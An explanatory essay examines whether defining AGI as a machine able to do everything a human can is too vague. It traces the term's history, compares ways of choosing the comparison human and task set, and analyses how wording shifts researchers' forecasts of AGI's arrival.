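# Defining AGI as the ability to do everything a human can: is it too vague, and does it avoid the question of what intelligence is?

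## What is AGI supposed to be, and what is the dispute about?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a machine with abilities as broad as a human's. The usual short definition is a machine that could do everything a human can, but nobody has settled what would count as meeting it. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) wrote that AI researchers hotly debate what the term means and whether it has a coherent meaning, while the largest technology companies and governments base decisions on it. Critics of the short definition complain that it is too loose to test a machine against and that it avoids the question of what intelligence is.

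### Narrow and general

Most AI systems so far have been narrow, meaning each does one task or a small family of tasks. The standard example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists it among the machines that beat every human at a single task. Deep Blue could not play cards or explain to Kasparov where he went wrong.

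A general system could apply its ability to different kinds of work. After winning the match, it could teach the rules to a child, book a hall for the rematch and write up the result for a newspaper, without anyone having to build a new program for each job. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can already do a fair part of that list. This is one reason the definition matters more now than it did when every AI system was clearly narrow.

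A system's breadth is separate from its level of skill. In his September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, George Musser points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but could barely produce a coherent sentence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence (a machine well beyond the best humans) or are asking whether the machine is conscious or has a soul. The short definition combines breadth and level, since "everything" sets the breadth and "a human" sets the level, and people can disagree about either.

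### Where the phrase came from

The idea of a machine that can do everything a human can is older than the term "AGI". Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date the remark to 1965. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many early forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960 and thinks people usually misread it. Simon was writing about the division of labour, and he argued that machines would be technically able to do any job but that people would keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as driving earth-moving equipment over rough ground or serving customers face to face.

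Another famous forecast comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quoted Marvin Minsky, also a founder of the field, as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found enough plain errors in the article to make the denial believable.

By the mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard the general problem was. The commercial successes of the next decade were narrow. For instance, a program called R1 configured customers' computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 was saving the firm an estimated $40 million a year.

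The words "artificial general intelligence" turn up in 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, in a paper about war. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland argued in *Nanotechnology and International Security* that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would upset the military balance between great powers, and he had to tell his readers what sort of AI he meant. His answer was a system with three features:

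- it rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed;
- it can acquire general knowledge and reason with it;
- it is usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

Gubrud cared whether such systems could replace human brains in running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. He added that they need not copy the brain or be "conscious". His definition therefore rests almost entirely on capability. The exception is the requirement about complexity and speed, which concerns the machinery and would be hard to justify if replacing people were all that mattered.

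Hardly anyone seems to have picked up the term from Gubrud. *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, by Ben Goertzel, describes how it came into circulation separately. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel asked his friends, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he used it for the book and then more widely. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

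The editors decided against "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same idea, partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed a needless insult to the builders of existing systems. The philosopher John Searle had also given "strong AI" a different meaning, concerning whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one, and the editors did not want their title to carry that meaning. Goertzel, who did most to spread the term they chose, acknowledges both of the present complaints about it. He writes that no real system will ever be totally general, and that outside some abstract mathematics nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

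The term "AGI" caught on as a way of calling researchers back to the field's original aim. In Scientific American's 2024 article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Mitchell explains that some researchers in the late 1990s and early 2000s thought their colleagues had become absorbed in training computers for single tasks, especially chess, and had lost sight of that aim.

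Joanna Bryson, now a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Germany, was working in AI research at the time. She told the magazine that the term was "a pejorative". In her view, it arbitrarily split the field into people trying to build a machine that could do everything humans do, whose work therefore counted as serious, and everyone else, whose work looked frivolous by comparison. She also thinks this was unfair because many of the narrow projects, including game-playing, later helped advance machine intelligence.

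Goertzel's recollections partly support her account. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with MIRI, a research institute in California, he says his working title for the book was "Real AI", but he dropped it as too edgy because narrow AI is real AI as well. He was trying to avoid the insult, but it is doubtful that he succeeded, because calling one group's work "general" implies that the rest are working on something less. The scorn also went the other way. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who talked of building real thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase".

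Twenty years on, the term had spread beyond the research community. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, Yoshua Bengio (2024) describes AGI as human-level capability across a broad spectrum of cognitive skills and says the leading AI companies have declared it a goal. The term had also reached government. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a meeting on AGI and global risk at which two members of the US Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, met national-security experts to discuss, among other things, what warning signs might show that AI was becoming more general and autonomous. By then some people, including four academics in a *Nature* commentary, were saying that AGI had already arrived. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* discusses their commentary.

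### Three ways to define a thing

A claim like that is hard to judge without knowing what kind of definition it relies on. Aspirin, for example, can be defined in different ways.

We can define aspirin by what it does, which is ease pain and reduce fever. Ibuprofen and paracetamol do the same, so this definition groups all three together. A pharmacologist might prefer to define aspirin by how it works, which is by blocking the enzymes that the body uses to make prostaglandins, substances that heighten pain. Ibuprofen also fits this definition, but paracetamol probably doesn't, because it seems to act mostly by another route. A chemist can define aspirin by what it is, acetylsalicylic acid, which excludes both of the other drugs. Philosophers call this last kind of answer the essence of a thing, meaning what makes it the kind of thing it is, as opposed to the signs by which people recognise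 it.

Each definition is respectable, and each draws the line in a different place. Applying them also requires different knowledge, because people can often tell whether something works without knowing how. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and patients could tell whether it helped their headaches even though nobody worked out how it acts on enzymes until the 1970s.

People have defined AGI in all three ways. "Everything a human can do" is a capability-based definition, which judges a system by what it can do, whatever it is made of and however it works. Julian Togelius (2025), in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, mentions other definitions based on a system's internal workings, which tend to exclude systems that only predict the next item in a sequence, however well they perform. Others require consciousness, which is closest to a requirement about what the machine is. A machine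 could meet the capability definition and fail the other two, so two people can agree on every fact about its performance and still disagree about whether it is an AGI. *Unsocial Intelligence*, by Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, classifies the definitions in use and concludes that they rest on incompatible values and assumptions. If that is right, more careful wording will not remove all of the disagreement.

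### The objection and the reply

Togelius, a computer scientist who wrote a book titled *Artificial General Intelligence*, raises the objection that the definition is too loose by asking what "everything" includes, and whether tying your shoelaces or falling in love counts as thinking. In its strongest form, the objection is that a usable definition lets two honest people examine the same machine and reach the same verdict, and this one doesn't. "Everything a human can do" doesn't specify which human, which tasks, or how well the machine must do them. Each examiner has to decide these things, and the verdict depends on what they decide. A claim that AGI will arrive by 2030 then can't be checked, because whoever made it can always choose the reading that turns out true.

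Some people reply that the critics are asking for the wrong thing. Meredith Ringel Morris of Google DeepMind, who led a much-discussed 2023 proposal for grading AI systems, told Scientific American that she and her colleagues deliberately focused on what an AI can do rather than how it does it. She agrees that whether language models replicate anything humanlike is an important scientific question. The argument for setting it aside is that the things people hope for and fear from AGI, such as new medicines, lost jobs and automated armies, all result from what machines can do. If a system can run a mine, the miners' prospects are the same whether or not it understands mining in some deeper sense. Alan Turing took a similar approach in 1950, when he proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of conversation.

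Defining AGI by capability is a good answer to critics who deny that general intelligence exists. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, compares general intelligence to phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that chemists once believed burning things released. 4gravitons' blog post *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) reproduces her argument and finds much of it convincing, but objects, as its title suggests, that she overlooks the term's economic meaning. The psychologist Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, likewise told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, in machines or in people, because different problems call for different abilities, some of which interfere with each other. Small children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning. Vallor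 and Gopnik may well be right, but a defender of the capability definition can accept all of this, because a machine could do every job on a list even if no single thing inside it deserved the name "general intelligence".

The same reply, that the machine's inner nature doesn't matter, does little to answer Togelius, because he is asking which jobs are on the list. Answering one complaint can leave the other unanswered. If a drug company promised a tablet to relieve every pain a person can have, the promise wouldn't involve any chemistry, but no laboratory could test it until somebody said which pains, in which patients, and how much relief would be enough.

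Morris's proposal is an example of this. It avoids the inner workings of AI systems, as she intended. But Scientific American points out that the 2023 paper does not specify which tasks to test, how many a system must do to count as general rather than narrow, or how to set the level of human skill for comparison. Morris says the choice of tasks remains "an active area of research".

Definitions that aim at a thing's essence can also be either exact or vague. Defining aspirin as acetylsalicylic acid states its essence exactly. Defining AGI as a conscious machine also aims at an essence, but it would be harder to test than the phrase Togelius objects to, because there is no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious.

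## What does "everything a human can do" leave open?

The short definition is still in use. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book about machine learning and games, gives a version of it limited to intellectual tasks and adds that very few humans are equally good at every kind of task. Because people's abilities differ, anyone applying the definition has to choose a comparison human, meaning the person or group to measure the machine against.

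### "A human"

"Everything a human can do" doesn't specify which human. In *Taboo "human-level intelligence"*, an online discussion, one participant had always taken "human-level" to mean the median person, or perhaps the mean, while another counted anything from the 10th percentile of human ability upwards. Professional definitions differ by more than that. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists one definition that requires the level of a "typical human" in most professions and another that requires a machine to match the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard. Shane Legg uses two standards, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*. His "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks most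 people typically perform, while his "full AGI" covers the whole human range, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies.

No single person could meet the standard for full AGI. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines "full" AGI in a similar way and acknowledges that only a large group of top experts combined would have that kind of intelligence. Humanity together can do even more than the best individual at each task, because some tasks, such as designing and building an airliner, are beyond any individual.

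To write down the main readings, let q(x, t) be how well x does task t, where higher is better. Let m be the machine, H the people we compare it with, and T the set of tasks that "everything" covers.

- **Best at each task:** for every t in T, q(m, t) ≥ the highest q(h, t) of anyone h in H.
- **Median at each task:** for every t in T, q(m, t) ≥ the median of q(h, t) over everyone h in H.
- **One whole person:** there is someone h in H such that, for every t in T, q(m, t) ≥ q(h, t).

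These can give different verdicts on the same machine. Here are some invented scores out of 100 for four people and one system.

| | Translating a contract | Completing a tax return | Planning a trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 30 | 55 |
| Ben | 40 | 85 | 45 |
| Carla | 35 | 50 | 95 |
| Dev | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Best person | 90 | 85 | 95 |
| Median | 55 | 45 | 50 |
| The system | 65 | 60 | 60 |

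The system is far below the best person at every task but above the median at all of them. It still doesn't match any one person across all the tasks, because Ana and Dev are better at translation, Ben at tax and Carla at planning. If we average each row, the system scores about 62, ahead of all four people. Whether it is "human-level" therefore depends on which of these comparisons we use.

Passing either the median test or the whole-person test doesn't guarantee passing the other. For example, a second system with exactly Dev's scores would match one whole person but fall below the median at tax and planning.

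None of the people in the table reaches the median at every task either. The whole-person reading is the only one that everybody passes, since each person matches themselves, but it can set the bar too low. If H includes toddlers, a machine only has to match one toddler. The definition therefore has to restrict H to, say, healthy adults, which brings back the question of which humans count.

All three formulas contain the words "for every t", so whether a machine counts as AGI depends on its weakest task. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, concluded that a machine whose skills develop at different rates will be far beyond human level at many of them by the time the last one catches up. Calling such a machine "human-level" suggests that it is about equal to people, when it would be extremely superhuman.

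We could let strengths make up for weaknesses, as the row averages do. AI Impacts (2014), a research project Katja Grace was writing for, considered calling a machine human-level if it was merely "competitive with a human". But companies already pay more for some machines than for a person, so a microscope might count as superhuman by this standard.

### Why almost nobody is average at everything

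Very few people may be at least as good as the average person at everything. Suppose there are ten abilities, and knowing how good someone is at one gives no clue about the others. Half of all people are above the median at any one ability, so the chance of being above it at all ten is ½ multiplied by itself ten times, or 1 in 1,024. With twenty abilities, the chance falls to about one in a million.

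But people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which raises the chance of being above the median on all ten. Assuming that scores follow a bell curve and that every pair of abilities has the same correlation, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly in step), the chance is about 3.6 per cent at a correlation of 0.3 and about 9 per cent at 0.5.

The second figure assumes a correlation of 0.5, so each score is the sum of a part that all ten share and a private part that varies just as much. To be above the median on all ten, a person's shared part has to outweigh the worst of the ten private parts. This is as likely as one particular draw being the largest of eleven independent draws from the same bell curve, so the chance is one in eleven. Even with a perfect correlation, the chance is only one half.

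Real correlations can be low. Mistridis, Egli and colleagues (2015), in *Considering the base rates of low performance in cognitively healthy older adults*, analysed ten scores from memory, language and drawing tests taken by 1,081 healthy people. Nearly all the correlations were below 0.35, and the highest were mostly between scores that overlapped by design. About 12 per cent of people had six or more scores in the bottom quarter. If the scores had been independent, the figure would have been about 2 per cent, so bad results cluster, and presumably good ones do too. The team had adjusted the scores for age, sex and education and had screened out people with relevant illnesses. This probably removed some of the correlation, so the chance of being above average at everything may be somewhat higher in the general population, though it would still be far below one half.

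The US Air Force found a similar problem with body measurements. In *The "Average Man"?*, Daniels (1952) searched the records of 4,063 airmen for one who was roughly average on ten measurements that matter for clothing, counting about the middle 30 per cent as average. Of these men, 1,055 were average in height, and 302 of those were also average in chest circumference. After five measurements, 28 men remained, whereas about six would have remained if the measurements were unrelated. No one was average on all ten. Daniels looked for men near the middle, not men at or above it, but the lesson for designers was the same, that a person who is average in every respect is very rare.

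### "Everything"

People usually narrow "everything" to cognitive tasks. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this leaves out physical tasks such as moving around, and adds that human cognition isn't general anyway. *A Definition of AGI* deliberately excludes physical tasks and uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that could take over the economy's work, including manual work.

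Cognitive tasks can't be cleanly separated from physical ones. To make a carbonara, another of Togelius's examples, a cook has to judge when to take the pan off the heat, which is surely thinking, while whisking eggs, which surely isn't. Much of nursing and hairdressing is similarly mixed.

Another option is to count only tasks that someone pays for. This excludes raising your own children and being a good friend, which most people would count among the things humans can do. It also brings in odd cases. AI Impacts points out that a few diners might prefer a human waiter, and that it would be silly to deny a machine the label "human-level" for that reason. In the 2016 and 2022 surveys of AI researchers that it cites, respondents were told to ignore aspects of a task in which being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury.

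Even if we agree that "everything" means paid, non-physical work, we still need to know what that work consists of. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* argues that nobody in AI has tried to find out. Its examples are skills that a list of job titles would miss. Planning a child's summer means handling hundreds of constraints about camps, friends and holidays while deciding which relatives to consult and when to follow up with them. A support specialist at a software company has to know when to give up and ask for help, whom to ask and what to ask for.

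Many definitions require a machine to do "most" tasks, or 90 per cent of them, but the share it can do depends on how we divide work into tasks. A machine that can't complete tax returns fails one task if all tax returns count as a single task, but hundreds if every form in every country counts separately.

### "Can do"

The q in the formulas also leaves several conditions unspecified. If the system in the table scored 60 on the tax return, Togelius would want to know whether it did so with or without further training, how much instruction it needed, how long it took and what it cost.

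Many jobs take people years of training, which makes it awkward to compare them with a machine. A sensible proposal is to compare the machine with a median person after both have had the training the job requires. The machine wouldn't then fail for not knowing one firm's internal procedures, which no new employee knows either. But if the person learns from ten examples and the machine from a million, it isn't clear that they have had the same training. Access to tools and colleagues raises a similar problem, because an accountant without a computer, reference books or colleagues is a much weaker standard than one who has them.

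The definition also leaves cost open. AI Impacts asks whether a machine that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year is human-level, and answers that people use the term in two ways and need both. Such a machine is relevant at any price if the worry is that it might acquire resources by illicit means, but it has to be about as cheap as a person if the question is what will happen to jobs. The surveys' definition is stricter than both, since it requires machines to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers".

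Small differences in error rate can also matter a lot. In a job of 100 steps where any mistake spoils the result, a worker who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish the job correctly about 37 per cent of the time. A worker who gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time will do so about 90 per cent of the time. The two would score nearly the same on a test of single steps, but only the second can do the job in the sense an employer cares about.

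Combining four comparison humans (typical adult, trained expert, best person at each task, humanity together), three task sets (cognitive, economic, physical as well) and a yes-or-no decision on each of training, tools and cost gives 96 definitions, before anyone has set an error rate. The phrase is underspecified, in the sense that whether a system counts as AGI depends on choices the phrase leaves open.

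### Tasks that do not exist yet

The most defensible definition of AGI that Togelius could come up with is an AI system that can do about 90 per cent of economically important tasks, leaving out those that require direct manipulation of the physical world. It would need little instruction and be competitive with an average human professional on speed, cost and quality. This settles most of the questions above, but he still thinks it is "irredeemably broken", because which tasks are economically important depends on the technology we already have.

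Togelius argues that if we take the economic definition literally, we have reached AGI several times already. Monks once made their living by copying books, and people used to earn wages as typesetters, until machines took over that work and people found other things to do. We could fix the list of tasks at those of January 2025, but then "AGI" would mean something else a year later. If we instead included every task that will ever become important, we'd have to wait decades to find out whether a machine qualified.

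The definition requires one system that does nearly all of the work people do, so the claim that we have already reached AGI several times is overstated. A printing press copied texts, but it couldn't keep accounts, teach or practise law.

Tying the definition to a date is also less of a problem than Togelius suggests. Statisticians measure inflation with a basket of goods that they revise from time to time, and the measure is still meaningful. A dated definition of AGI would be less grand than the original, but people could test a machine against it.

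His point about future tasks is stronger, because no test today can include a job that nobody has thought of. We can still have evidence about whether a machine could do such jobs, just as an employer in 1990 could have good reason to think a bright recruit would cope with whatever office work became. This evidence would concern how well the machine learns unfamiliar work rather than what it can do now.

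Legg deals with the missing list of tasks by proposing a search for failures. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that if people make some effort and can't come up with a cognitive task at which the machine falls below human performance, then it is an AGI for all practical purposes. This is probably the best available way to handle an open-ended "everything", but the result depends on who searches and for how long, and the searchers still need to know which human to compare the machine with.

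### Definitions that most people fail

Some people object that the definition is too demanding. If AGI has to do anything any human can do, it has to do what Einstein did, and almost nobody could pass. Commentators can then call AGI a human-level milestone while saying it is distant because machines don't meet a standard that nearly all humans also fail to meet. On this view, a definition of general intelligence should at least include the average person.

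The complaint about the label is fair, but given the arithmetic above, it is harder to fix than it looks. Lowering the standard from the best person to the median person at each task still excludes nearly everybody. Even with a pass mark that 90 per cent of adults can meet on each of ten independent tasks, only about 35 per cent can pass all ten. To include most people, a definition has to compare the machine with a single person across all the tasks, or let it fail some of them.

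It isn't clear that a definition of AGI has to set a bar that most people would pass. Most people never make a scientific discovery, and discoveries are a large part of what people hope for or fear from AGI. In *No Virginia AGI is not imminent*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, responds to Legg's remark that some people now set the bar so high that most humans wouldn't pass it. Marcus says that humans are terrible at long multiplication, and that he would never buy a calculator that was merely better than the average human. He is right about what a buyer wants, but a machine can be too unreliable to buy and still be as capable as an average person. Anyone can use the higher standard, as *Keep the Future Human* does, as long as they don't call it human-level.

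### A set that nobody can list

A more radical objection is that "human-level intelligence" is incoherent, and the argument for this uses an idea from set theory. Mathematicians once assumed that any description picks out a set. In 1901 Bertrand Russell asked about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. If it contains itself, then by its own description it doesn't, and if it doesn't, then it does. Mathematicians avoided the contradiction by allowing a description only to select members from a set we already have.

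Human abilities supposedly resemble Russell's set because they refer to themselves. People can learn how to learn, and each round of reflection adds a new ability to the list. The proposed solution is to start from a defined domain, such as the paid knowledge work listed in job descriptions, and state which part of it a machine can do.

The comparison with Russell's paradox fails because Russell's description leads to a contradiction, and a list that keeps growing doesn't. Nobody can write down all the even numbers, but they still form a set because we have a rule for deciding what belongs. "Everything a human can do" lacks such a rule, so it is underspecified, which is a lesser fault than incoherence and one that people can repair. Using job descriptions to repair it is reasonable but incomplete, since they leave out things like knowing when to ask for help, and the jobs themselves change.

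### *The Relativity of AGI*

Majumdar (2026) gives the most formal version of the objection in *The Relativity of AGI*. He argues that a machine can be an AGI only relative to four things: a family of tasks T, a distribution μ that gives each task a weight, a measure of performance Π, and a budget B of computing power, memory, examples, time and tools. He writes this as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where A is the system.

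The system then has to satisfy nine conditions. The simplest, breadth, requires it to reach a pass mark θ with probability at least 1 − δ on a task drawn at random according to μ, where δ is the share of failures we will tolerate. Other conditions concern learning, transfer between tasks and knowing how likely one is to succeed. The weights are a useful addition because people must then say how they are counting tasks.

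Majumdar goes on to prove several theorems, but they support less than he claims. One states that the same system can be an AGI under one weighting and not under another. To prove it, he puts all the weight on a single task the system does well, and then all of it on a single task it does badly. But a weighting with only one task doesn't test generality. The proof leaves open whether sensible weightings, with thousands of varied tasks, would give different results for any real system.

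Another theorem is meant to show that "arbitrarily small" changes in the weights can destroy a system's status as an AGI, but its proof needs a change larger than δ. Suppose we tolerate failure on 5 per cent of tasks and the system currently fails none. If we move 1 per cent of the weight onto tasks it can't do, it still passes 99 per cent and remains an AGI. A tiny change is enough only if the system was already close to the failure limit.

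Majumdar also argues that no procedure can reliably certify a system as an AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which says that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. But the theorem depends on the fact that some programs run for ever, so an observer can't always tell whether to keep waiting. Majumdar's systems have a time budget, so an examiner can run one until its time is up and mark the result. If there are too many tasks to try them all, the examiner can test a sample and state a margin of error.

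A statement about AGI needs a task set, weights, a measure and a budget before anyone can check it. Majumdar goes further and concludes that statements without them are "undefined", and that forecasts of AGI which omit them are category errors. That is too strong, because people leave such things to context all the time. People understand "This soup is hot" even though it doesn't mention a temperature or a comparison.

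### Competence without a list

The natural reply to all of these objections is that ordinary words work without a full list of what they cover. Nobody has written down everything a competent adult can do or everything a fluent speaker of French can say, yet employers and teachers use "competent" and "fluent" every day. Such words are vague, with clear cases on both sides and no sharp boundary, but they are still useful. The lack of a list therefore can't by itself disqualify "everything a human can do".

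The reply is good but incomplete, because it matters why these words work. A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour, then licenses them to drive on every road in the country. This is reasonable because the examiner knows that human abilities come in familiar combinations, so a small sample is good evidence about the rest. Someone who can handle a roundabout one day can handle one the next, will recognise a cyclist in an unusual hat, and won't suddenly forget what a red light means.

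We can't assume that abilities come in the same bundles in a machine. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that AI systems have different strengths and weaknesses from humans, which makes direct comparison difficult, and quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's description of them as "alien beings". If a person translates a difficult contract well, we can be fairly sure that they can also plan a trip, but with a machine we have to check. Examiners therefore can't rely on the short test that is enough for a person. They need something closer to the long list, or at least a search as thorough as the one Legg proposes.

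Everyday judgement does settle the extreme cases. Deep Blue was not an AGI, and a machine that beat the best humans at every task anyone could devise would be one on any reading that concerns capability. Machines like the system in the table, which beats the median person at everything but does not match any individual person, fall in between. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026) announced that AGI had arrived, and they consider the evidence clear. A reader who compares the machines with the best person at each task could accept all of that evidence and still deny that AGI has arrived.

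## Does the vagueness matter?

The vagueness seems to matter. Surveys of AI researchers suggest that a small change in the definition's wording can move the expected arrival of human-level machines by more than half a century.

### The same question in two forms

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the third survey, from autumn 2023. The researchers contacted had all recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them replied, about 15 per cent.

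The team asked in two ways when machines would outperform people at everything. It asked 1,714 respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked 774 about "full automation of labor", which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation counts as fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". In both versions, the team made the usual exception for roles such as jury service and told respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption", so a machine would count even if nobody used it.

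The two milestones should arrive at about the same time. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as examining patients, deciding whether to operate, and operating. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of these, and any extra work in combining them is also a task. Full automation might come slightly earlier, since a task that belongs to no occupation could delay only the first milestone.

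Instead, the combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task by 2047, but not of doing every occupation until 2116.

Every round has produced a similar result. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first, in which 352 researchers took part and the even-odds date for full automation was 122 years away. The newest figures come from answers that AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. Their even-odds dates were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

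| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap has narrowed since 2022 but is still longer than most careers. The latest answers were more than 18 months old when they were published. The sample also probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts recruits from.

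### Where the 69 years come from

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possible explanations. One is that only the task question came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Someone who expects a world war or a ban on AI research might therefore give a later date for occupations. This could explain some of the gap, but it could explain most of the gap only if respondents thought such a disruption very likely.

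The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to give dates for four of them (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then name a job they expected to be among the last automated. The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics, roughly the respondents' own field. People who have just pictured the hardest case will probably take the word "all" literally. People who see only the words "every task" may think of a wide range of ordinary tasks and forget that a single task machines can't do is enough to delay the milestone.

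Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents also misread the occupation question. They may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or taken the question to be about when businesses would replace their staff. The second mistake is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published by the research organisation RAND, states that full automation of labor "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", although the survey had told respondents that it did not. Large language models drafted most of the review, but the human researchers who checked its facts did not catch the error.

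Part of the gap could in principle come from how the team combined the answers. It asked each person for three estimates, such as the years by which they would put the chance at 10, 50 and 90 per cent. It then fitted a smooth curve to each person's estimates, averaged the curves and took the year in which the average reached 50 per cent. When opinion is split, a few people can change that year a lot. Suppose 45 people out of 100 are certain that machines will be able to do every job by 2080, and the other 55 are certain that it won't happen before 2300. The average stays at 45 per cent for 220 years and reaches 50 per cent only after 2300. If six of the 55 switched to the earlier date, the average would reach 50 per cent by 2080.

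Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found a split of this kind in the 2023 answers to the occupation question. For 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents had curves close to zero and another had curves close to certainty. The averaged curve doesn't reach 80 per cent until 2843. Among people asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50 per cent, the median answer was 20 years away for tasks and 70 years away for occupations, so averaging didn't create the gap between the two.

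The format of the question changes the forecast even when the definition stays the same. The survey gave all respondents the same definition of high-level machine intelligence, then asked half of them to give a year for each of several probabilities and the other half to give a probability for each of several years. The first format gave a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second, within 34 years.

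This makes the surveys weaker evidence against loose definitions than they first appear. Most respondents probably had no settled date in mind, and people without one are easily swayed by details, whether or not the details concern the definition. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject undefined or unstable rather than divided.

The gap does more harm when people repeat one date without the other. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. A reader of those six would probably conclude that researchers expect human-level machines around 2047, although the same survey also supports a date in the next century.

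Adamczewski deals with this by treating the two versions as one question, pooling the answers and using the median respondent's curve, which reaches 50% probability in 2073. That is a reasonable summary if people understood both versions the same way. But if many of them thought about robots or hiring decisions when answering only one version, 2073 blends answers to different questions.

### Harder definitions and earlier dates

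The two AI Impacts questions are nearly the same, but the definitions in other forecasts differ more. One of the strictest appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) from April and May of that year. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks.

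An earlier survey also used 90 per cent, but set a much weaker requirement. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 milestone that machines would reach when, collectively, they could do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Machines could reach that milestone while failing at everything a judge does, because judging is a tiny share of all tasks. The Institute's wording rules this out by applying the 90 per cent within each occupation.

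The Institute's definition settles most of the choices that "everything a human can do" leaves open, but it hasn't entirely prevented confusion. A footnote on the same page describes the standard as "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is much higher than the definition's threshold of being better than nine professionals out of ten.

The Institute also asked about AGI indirectly, by having panelists forecast whether more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when. The median expert put the chance at 80 per cent and, assuming it happens, gave 2050 as the median year. The superforecasters' year was 2047. Someone who held exactly the experts' figures would put the chance by 2050 at 40 per cent (half of 80) and would reach even odds later in the 2050s.

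Such details are easy to leave out. According to a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the Institute corrected an earlier report that had presented a forecast of what panelists would say about AI in 2030 as a plain probability.

Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, has two AGI questions. On 26 July 2026, it listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI", with about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", with about 1,900. Metaculus settles these questions by fixed criteria, which for the second question include robotics. These forecasts are easier to check than the Institute's, but a system could meet the criteria and still be unable to do much of what people do.

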